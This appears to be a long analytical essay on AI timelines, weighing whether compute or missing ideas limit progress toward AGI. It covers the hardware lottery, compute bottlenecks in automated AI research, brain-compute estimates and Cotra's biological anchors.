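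Some evidence suggests that useful ideas don't require the largest computers. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in two recent language models and estimated the compute used to develop each. He found that a cap on compute would be unlikely, by itself, to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. All 36 are also improvements to the training of language models, so they are weak evidence of how hard it is to find a replacement for language models.

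### LeCun and Sutskever on new ideas

Two better-known researchers also think that ideas have become the limit, without sharing Byrnes's view of compute. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve a model by enlarging it. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, and said that the field was returning to an age of research, only with bigger computers. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while a model that does well on difficult tests can still keep making the same simple mistake. He expected systems that learn as well as people in 5 to 20 years.

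Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, has continued to argue in 2026 that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks text contains too little information for a system to learn how the physical world behaves. The systems he proposes would learn largely from video and predict what happens next in abstract terms, ignoring unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. They would use those predictions to plan.

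Under either argument, AGI could need more compute than a gaming graphics card provides. Sutskever thinks research needs a fair amount of compute, though not the largest cluster in existence, and points out that the original Transformer experiments used no more than 64 GPUs from 2017. A successful new method could still need a very large computer to reach its full ability. LeCun's proposal would also train neural networks by gradient descent, on data much bulkier than text. Someone can therefore agree with both men that an idea is missing and still expect a company with a lot of compute to reach AGI first. The size of the computer would be nearly irrelevant only if Byrnes's much lower estimate of the compute needed is right.

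### Whether weaker versions would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, objects in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that a team will have a worse version of the algorithm before it has the most efficient one, and that somebody can make the worse version useful by running it on far more chips. He expects a system that automates large parts of AI research to appear on a very big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. People might also get useful results sooner by combining the early version with language models or training it on human text. In that case the new architecture would still matter, but the owners of the big clusters would probably be the first to benefit from it.

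Greenblatt doesn't accept that a simple core leads to quick development either. Much of a modern language model has a simple core too, which he thinks would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting from there to today's systems took many years of research. Byrnes answers in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the gains from that research, to the extent they were real, came from language models' reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like system would not share.

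Byrnes answers the main objection mostly by arguing that weak versions of a brain-like system will exist but hardly anyone will notice them, because they will do nothing that language models can't already do better. Language models quickly gain a great deal of human ability by imitating text, while a brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, much as AlphaZero learned board games by playing itself. But children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a grammatical language created a sign language of their own, which no language model would do without text to learn from. By the time a brain-like system does something new, Byrnes argues, most of the work of developing it will be over.

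Another objection in the comments is that evolution can only make small changes that are useful straight away, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many separate improvements, perhaps 20, each of which made the animal a little smarter. A team that had found half of them would have a partial AGI, and might then spend years looking for the others. A reply compares copying the brain to taking apart a steam engine to copy it. Inventors developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Similarly, researchers who copy the brain may not find its parts in the order evolution added them.

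Both sides can cite AlphaZero. Byrnes says that making it play as well as a skilled human took a lot of work, and making it superhuman took very little more. Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times the compute, and notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. If the first human-level system runs on a gaming card, a team can get 300 times the compute by renting a few hundred more chips, but if it already fills a large data centre, the same increase could take years. The dispute over weaker versions therefore depends on how much compute the first working version needs, which neither side can show.

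Greenblatt seems more plausible on the general pattern, because new technologies usually work badly and expensively before they work well. Byrnes's case is an exception only if partial versions are useless even with a very large computer. One commenter gave a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 high-end data-centre chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of every better-funded group. They gave about 10% to the looser claim that some sudden advance will be worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can do AI research by itself. A new architecture could therefore bring AGI much sooner without arriving the way Byrnes describes.

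### Decades of neuroscience

Another commenter pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. Byrnes agrees that there are dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations built on them are toy models. He takes this as a sign that something important remains to be discovered, but it is equally good evidence that the discovery is very hard to make.

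He also concedes that valuable technologies rarely arrive long after they first became possible. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He adds that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, despite a long-standing million-dollar prize, yet the proof may be short and elegant. That is a fair answer to people who think a simple algorithm would have been found by now. It doesn't help predict when one will be found, because mathematicians have been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859.

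Some readers think researchers may already have found the right architecture. One quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same reader notes that several rival architectures have roughly matched the Transformer without clearly beating it, and infers that the remaining gains come mostly from scale. Another reader replies that these architectures could all have the same limit because they share a general approach.

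### Timelines without language models

The commenter who called neuroscience an old field also argued that the success of language models is the only reason anyone expects AGI very soon. The commenter saw no compelling reason to expect something much better in the next five or ten years if language models are a dead end. Language models might invent their own successor, but they would presumably have to become as good as human researchers first.

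Byrnes doubts that language models will find the new method. He expects them to help with research in the way that search engines and programming libraries do. He also says he wouldn't much care if they did find it, because he is writing about what happens afterwards. But it matters a great deal for a forecast. If language models have to become good researchers before anyone finds the better algorithm, the date of the discovery depends on how quickly they improve, which depends in large part on compute.

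Byrnes's own reasons for not ruling out an early date have little to do with whether language models succeed. Deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012, and it took only five years to get from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. He thinks a new method could go faster, because nobody would need to build huge data centres or train a new generation of experts first. But the Transformer already existed in 2018, so those five years were spent developing a known idea, and researchers are still waiting for the idea behind brain-like AGI. Byrnes himself doubts that anyone will get there in under five years.

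A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* gives a better reason to expect a discovery soon. It estimates, very roughly, that a human brain performs 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime. A training run of about that size cost around $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later, so a laboratory with $20 million could try 100 designs at the 2025 price and more than 600 at the later one. For most of the history of neuroscience, nobody could afford even one such run, so the field's long failure is weaker evidence against a discovery in the coming decade than it seems. The commenter still put the chance of AGI within ten years at only about 20% if progress in language models fizzled. Someone else asked why one lifetime should be the right amount when evolution drew on so much more experience, and the commenter agreed that both possibilities deserve some weight.

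Falling compute prices would do less to bring AGI closer on Byrnes's estimate than on larger ones. He guesses that a full training run would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would have cost about $13,000 at 2025 prices, an amount an ordinary university group could afford. The less compute AGI needs, the longer researchers have had enough of it, and the more of the remaining delay comes from not knowing what to run.

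## The case that compute decides which architectures are found

Hardware may be part of the reason researchers don't know what to run. They test a new idea for a learning system by building it, and the result depends on the computer as well as the idea. On the third view, compute and architecture are not independent causes, because researchers keep the ideas that do well on the machines they have, and with different machines would have kept different ideas.

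### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins "because it is suited to the available software and hardware" and not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, dates from 1963, and researchers reinvented it twice before combining it with convolutional networks in 1989. Most of the components of deep networks (those with many layers) were in place by then, but researchers did not widely accept such networks as promising until decades later.

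Hooker attributes this to the chips. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, can follow any list of complicated instructions, but works through them in sequence and fetches its data over a single channel to memory. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes a vast number of simple operations that could all happen at once. The memory channel limited how fast a CPU could do this, so nobody could train networks with many layers.

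In the early 1980s, some researchers argued in essays that neural networks would need massively parallel machines, and several groups built parallel machines over the next two decades. Most of those machines were designed for logic programming, the dominant approach to AI in that period. The market for the few neural network chips was too small to pay for custom silicon. The hardware that eventually worked was the GPU, which came from video games. GPUs do many simple calculations in parallel because drawing images requires it, and researchers started to train neural networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

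The kind of chip mattered more here than the amount of computing power, so a graph of computation per dollar for CPUs would have been a poor guide to when neural networks would succeed. But the chips may not fully explain the success. Researchers also had much larger collections of labelled images by then, and Hooker herself says it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Neural networks are one of the few ideas that have been tried on both unsuitable and suitable hardware. If an idea failed in 1990 and nobody has tried it since on a suitable machine, we don't know whether it would have worked.

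She suspects that the lottery has become harder to escape, because chip makers now design AI chips around the multiplications that current neural networks use. Capsule networks, vision systems meant to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on CPUs, but in 2019 two researchers reported that they ran very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. A new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it paid off only if people used it for more than three years, so makers had good reason to favour methods that already had customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it one token at a time. If chips suit Transformers best, developers may neglect diffusion even if it would be better in the long run.

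Algorithms can also influence which chips get built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would also create a market for those chips. This is realistic for a company that designs its own chips, but much less so for a university group with an unusual idea and a budget for renting GPUs.

### Algorithms that keep pace with chips

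If better hardware helps people find better algorithms, the two should improve together in other fields as well. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace compared them in logic problems, chess and Go, physics simulation, factoring large numbers, mathematical optimisation and machine learning. She found that the gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as the gains from better hardware. The economist Robin Hanson thought this an odd coincidence, since there is no obvious reason for algorithms to improve about as fast as hardware. He suggested that hardware causes much of the algorithmic progress, because cheaper computing lets people try more algorithms.

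That is plausible, but evidence from six fields doesn't rule out a common cause. Computing attracted money and talent throughout the period, which would have improved both chips and algorithms even if neither had helped the other.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that fast computers favor brute-force methods, such as generating many candidates and discarding the failures, over methods that require deep understanding. If a search for a new learning rule takes a million trials at $1,000 each, it costs a billion dollars, and hiring theorists is the better bet. If the price falls to $1 a trial, the search costs a million dollars, about as much as employing a few theorists for a couple of years. Cheaper compute can therefore bring every approach to AGI closer and also change the order in which they succeed.

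### What known innovations cost to develop

Barnett offers more direct evidence in his catalogue of 36 innovations. He chose two openly available models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He listed the methods that these models and their predecessors used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. For each method, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

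The Transformer experiments took little compute. Barnett estimates that they used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs, which would take less than six days at the machine's peak speed. One H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, could in principle do the same computation overnight.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a limit on compute would have blocked. Limiting each team to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have blocked about half of the 36, and so would a limit of eight H100s. The two limits would not have blocked exactly the same innovations, because nine of the methods involved almost no training. Most of those nine are faster ways to do the same calculation, so their inventors only had to run a few steps to check that they worked, but they often needed a very large cluster to run those steps. Barnett doubts how much a cap could achieve because even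 limits this tight would have left about half of the list available.

However, the compute used for innovations that did involve substantial training grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while computation per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3. The catalogue's latest architecture change, from May 2024, used almost 4,000 times as much compute as the Transformer. If the trend continues, the median innovation of this kind will take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and the median team will have the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Researchers may have used up the ideas that take little compute to test, or people who own more chips may run bigger experiments whether or not they need to.

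The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They leave out failed experiments and later checks that a method still helps in large models, but researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. The count also gives every innovation the same weight, so losing the Transformer would matter no more than losing a slightly better way to split words into tokens.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

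A small experiment can make a good idea look bad. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but helps little or even hurts at low compute. From published results, the paper estimates a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the model for each token. It classes both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods it examined have gains below 2. If this is right, small experiments are most likely to miss the most valuable ideas.

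They tested five of the methods by training small GPT-2 models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. The gain is the number of steps the standard model took to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model took.

| Method | What it changes | Class | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Shares part of the attention calculation to save memory | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
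| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some earlier ones | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encodes the distance between tokens | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Rearranges the attention calculation to suit GPU memory | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

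The two compute-dependent methods improved with size, but only from harmful to neutral, so they never helped at the scales tested. The methods classified as independent of compute lost much of their advantage in the larger model, which is inconsistent with that classification. The gain reported for sparse attention at the larger size also conflicts with the rule for calculating gains. Sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the standard model (3.418 against 3.542), so its gain should be at least 1. The experiment tested only two sizes, about a factor of two apart, so it is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some gains grow with compute is better support for the idea.

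FlashAttention shows how closely the benefit of a good idea can depend on the chip it runs on. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, with almost the same number of steps, by moving less data between a GPU's fast and slow memory. On a chip with a different memory layout, the same method might not save any time.

Sanderson and colleagues also discuss DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that better methods can make up for scarce hardware. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours to train it, while a version of Llama 3 that performed no better took 30.8 million on superior chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and the two models differ in many ways, but an elevenfold gap is hard to dismiss entirely.

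DeepSeek saved compute partly with methods that had taken an unusual amount of compute to develop, so its example doesn't show that scarce hardware is enough to find such methods. Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations includes five of DeepSeek's own. Three of those five, including its version of mixture of experts, took more than 10²³ FLOP to develop, and only seven of the 36 took that much. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

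### Whether AI researchers would remove the limit

So far, people have done this research. If AI systems could do it, ideas and code would become plentiful, but experiments would still need chips. Progress could then speed up greatly or stall, depending on how far thinking can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics for this. Let K be the compute available for research and L the amount of research labour, human or AI. The effective research effort is

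F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so researchers can make up for missing experiments by choosing and designing them better. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers eventually stops helping unless compute also grows.

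Suppose K and L both start at 1 with equal weights, so F is also 1, and the supply of AI researchers then becomes unlimited. If σ is above 1, F grows without limit. If σ is about 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), F can never exceed 2⁵, or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar figure for the same ρ, a speed-up of about 30 times. Compute is then a bottleneck in the economist's sense, but software would still make a year's progress in about twelve days. As σ approaches zero, the speed-up disappears, because each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments.

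Whitfill and Wu combine this with an equation for how fast algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI does the research, better algorithms also mean more AI researchers on the same chips. If σ is above 1, explosive growth on fixed hardware requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, it requires φ alone to exceed 1, which they find implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then have caused explosive growth without AI.

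The estimates of σ are based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between people and compute from 2014 to 2024. The first measures compute in operations and gives σ = 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second measures it in near-frontier experiments, the number of runs at about the scale of a leading model that the research compute could support, and gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

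A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of an operation falls to a tenth of what it was, and a laboratory comes to use fifty times as much research compute per employee. The laboratory seems to be replacing people with compute because compute has become cheap. But suppose a leading model also takes fifty times as much compute to train. A near-frontier experiment then costs five times as much as before, and the laboratory runs the same number per employee as it used to. In that case, it seems to be paying more for experiments it can't do without.

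The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu, lacking better data, assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. The two sources may define these categories differently, but the gap between their figures shows how little outsiders know about how laboratories divide their compute.

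Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives this as a reason progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware. But the gain disappears if the important experiments must be nearly as large as a leading model, because the same algorithms make the leading model more capable too, and researchers can still do only as many runs of that size as before. Tom Davidson accepts that the most important experiments are roughly this size. He also suggests that hardware growth may have kept making easy discoveries available by letting researchers look for algorithms at scales nobody had been able to try. That source of progress would end if the hardware stopped growing.

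Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025) that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve them. The obvious experiment would randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra compute to others, then compare their progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that this would be expensive. They suggest using AI agents in place of the extra researchers, or asking research managers what they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

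AI researchers could also duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026) observes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second identical factory doubles output, while a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. The exponent λ accounts for some of this duplication. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times the research effort gives ten times the progress. But such a formula still puts no upper limit on progress, which assumes that research can be divided among any number of virtual workers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes Trammell as objecting to that assumption. If some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, neither more chips nor more AI researchers will remove the delay.

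Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. For acceleration to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive by 2026. Scores had risen about 16 points by then, so the reported gain was only 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, but it also seems to be rising.

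That calculation assumes that algorithmic improvements are equally useful at every scale, which is false on the third view. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), one of the newest models of the process, leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiment compute. AI systems that do research also take up chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

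One test suggests that AI agents can run out of ideas before they run out of compute. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task with cheap experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first but roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors could keep finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1%. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence.

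### What small experiments might find

The most serious objection to the third view is that a truly different method might not need large experiments. Nearly all the evidence that research needs a lot of compute comes from people improving Transformers, who test their ideas at scale because the main attraction of Transformers is that they keep getting better with scale. That evidence may not apply to people looking for a different kind of learning system. Byrnes expects the method that leads to AGI to run on very little compute.

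Cunningham and colleagues show how much turns on this with a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the ability of an AI system, A the quality of its algorithms and T its training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 then leaves C at 100, because there is not enough compute to use the better algorithms. If AI progress works this way, even a brilliant automated researcher soon stops making progress without new chips.

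But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that need scale because scale was growing and those were the ones worth looking for. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for methods that do more with small training runs, as many university groups already do. Barnett thinks strict limits on compute could have the same effect. Compute would still influence which ideas people found, as the third view holds, but a shortage would redirect research without necessarily stopping it.

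The history of neural networks doesn't clearly support either side. People invented the main components on computers that could barely run them, so the idea didn't require large machines. But small networks gave the rest of the field little reason to believe in the idea, and it took decades for better chips to make it convincing. A new method could avoid that delay if its advantage were visible in a small model, for example if it learned a language from as few words as a child hears. If the advantage appeared only at 10²⁶ FLOP, a single test would cost tens of millions of dollars at 2025 prices, and the inventors would have to raise the money with small models that looked no better than a Transformer.

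## How much compute human-level ability requires

The human brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence, so most estimates of the compute AGI needs start there. Some people estimate how fast a brain computes, in FLOP/s, which suggests how fast a computer would have to be to run an AGI. Others estimate how much computation goes into producing a capable adult, in FLOP, which suggests how much it would take to train one. The second estimate usually matters more for predicting when AGI will arrive, because an AGI has to be trained before anyone can run it.

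### How fast the brain computes

An estimate of the brain's compute in FLOP/s describes a computer that could do the brain's work, since neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. The estimate depends heavily on what the estimator counts.

Moravec counted the instructions in programs that did the same job as a piece of neural tissue. He chose the retina because neuroscientists understand its computations unusually well. In his 1998 article, he estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain, up from 10¹³ in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. The method assumes that the rest of the brain does as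 much useful computing for its size as the retina does.

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. But 200 times a second is about as fast as a typical neuron can fire, and most fire far less often, so his estimate describes a brain running constantly at full speed.

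The most thorough review is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer.

In his 2020 report "How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?", Joe Carlsmith puts the most trust in an estimate based on the brain's mechanisms. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the junctions between neurons), and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. At one operation per signal, the brain performs roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If a signal needs up to 100 operations, the top of the range rises to 10¹⁷.

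A second method generalises Moravec's, estimating the brain's compute by scaling up from artificial systems that imitate the retina or the visual cortex. Carlsmith gives it less weight, partly because nobody knows how typical those regions are of the whole brain. Some recent neural network models of retinal cells also suggest much higher estimates than Moravec's.

The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least a few bits, the brain can't do the equivalent of much more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He only briefly discusses the last method, which uses the brain's communication bandwidth.

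Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. "Enough" is the important word. It is easier to show that some amount of computing would do than that nothing less would, and a better algorithm than the brain's might need far less. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. (Emulating one particular brain would probably take more.)

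By 2020, Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 400 times Carlsmith's central figure. A $10,000 chip could do about 10¹⁴. Memory can be a limit too. One researcher who simulated a brain lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its connections, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. The software must also be trained, which can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

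### A lifetime of computation

People also need training, and it is easy to estimate how much computation theirs involves. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 6 × 10²³ FLOP by age 18 and about 10²⁴ by age 32, so the choice of age hardly matters. The brain's rate matters much more. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives totals from about 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP by age 32.

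Developers have already trained models with more compute than the central estimate for a human lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or a third of a lifetime. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, or twenty lifetimes. Published estimates put GPT-4.5, released in 2025, above 10²⁶, which is more than a hundred lifetimes and beyond the top of the range. A lifetime's worth of compute is also no longer expensive. A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* priced a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP at about $200,000, which implies that 10²⁴ would cost less than $700,000.

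Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, remarked in 2022 that if a lifetime's computation were enough for human-level AI, OpenAI should have reached it by accident while building a prototype of GPT-4. It did not, which rules out the crudest version of the idea, that any reasonable learning system reaches human ability once it has used as much computation as a person does in a lifetime.

In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes an assumption that would make the brain a useful benchmark: people find the best algorithm for a given amount of compute soon after they get that much compute. If so, machines should match the brain by the time they have as much compute as it does, and sooner if the brain's algorithm is a poor one. They didn't, so either people haven't found an algorithm as good as the brain's, or the comparison leaves something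 out.

The lifetime figure probably leaves something out, because it doesn't count the evolution that shaped the structure of a newborn's brain. Zador's argument about innate wiring suggests this could be a large omission. But Byrnes can accept every number here and say that the brain has a better learning algorithm, which nobody has found yet. A delay of a few years isn't strong evidence against the lifetime figure either. The writer Gwern Branwen, in the same discussion, treats enough compute as a prerequisite for the research, which then takes time of its own.

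Brains and Transformers also use their operations very differently. A Transformer with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, say 3 × 10¹⁴, could train on only about 560 million tokens with 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had less than a thousandth as many parameters and was trained on roughly 500 times as much text. A person apparently learns with an enormous network and little experience, and nobody knows how to train a Transformer that way.

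### From the brain to a date

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) tries to account properly for training. Each biological anchor is an estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020.

Ajeya Cotra started from Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and raised it to 10¹⁶ because she thought the architectures of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than the brain. She then estimated the number of parameters. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they run, and a model working at human speed would run 0.1 to 10 times a second, judging by how fast people talk, read and react. From the wide range this gave, she chose a central value of about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.

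Cotra then estimated the training compute as

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its own experience, and P is its number of parameters. KP^α is the number of training examples, which grows with model size, where K and α are fitted constants. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how many seconds of experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback on what it did. Feedback comes after almost every word for someone learning to write grammatical sentences, but may take years for someone learning to run a company.

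Yudkowsky puts the number of examples in Cotra's model at about 10¹³. With F at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a 100-second horizon gives 10³¹ FLOP, and a one-year horizon (3 × 10⁷ seconds) gives 3 × 10³⁶. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

She added three anchors that don't rely on this formula in the same way. One is the human lifetime. Another treats the genome as the model's parameters, on the ground that evolution searched for short genomes that could grow into large brains. The last adds up the computation of every nervous system in evolutionary history: 10¹⁶ seconds, times 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment, times 10⁵ FLOP/s each. The last figure is so low because nearly all the animals are nematode worms. These are the rounded totals and weights that Alexander gives:

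| Anchor | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low. Cotra's own medians for the three networks are a little higher, from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸. She also adjusted the lifetime anchor up to a median of about 10²⁸, because human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. Developers had therefore passed the unadjusted figure but not hers.

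In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP, the middle of Cotra's range, would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute required every two to three years, and the price of an operation to halve every two and a half. Together these would halve the cost of the run about every 15 months, bringing it down to about $150 billion by 2040. She expected the largest budget for one training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, which gives about $180 billion in 2040. On these round numbers, somebody could afford the 10³³ FLOP run by about 2040.

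Her full model gives later dates, partly because it includes much more demanding anchors and limits spending on a training run to 1% of national GDP. It gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

When Alexander tried his own assumptions in her spreadsheet, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. His changes partly offset each other. He assumed that algorithms would improve faster, which moves the date earlier, but also that chips would get cheaper more slowly and that the spending limit would be a tenth of hers, which move it later. The small shift is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is robust, and it doesn't show how much any one assumption matters.

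### Watts, spaceships and brains

Yudkowsky thinks this method would have failed however carefully it was applied. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they will also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how the brain turns computation into thought or how the first AGI will.

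Alexander illustrates the worry with an imaginary Victorian who wants to know when people will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so he expects space travel once ships are as large as the Moon. The biggest ship of 1858 is about 200 metres long, and ship size doubles every 18 years. Alexander deliberately sets the Moon's diameter at 350 kilometres, a tenth of the real figure, which gives 2052 as the date for spaceships.

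Karnofsky replies, in a passage Alexander quotes, that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if watts behaved the way compute does. AI would have to improve systematically as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and begin to succeed at vision and speech within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure available. Watts fail this test, since any desktop computer uses more than the brain's 20 watts.

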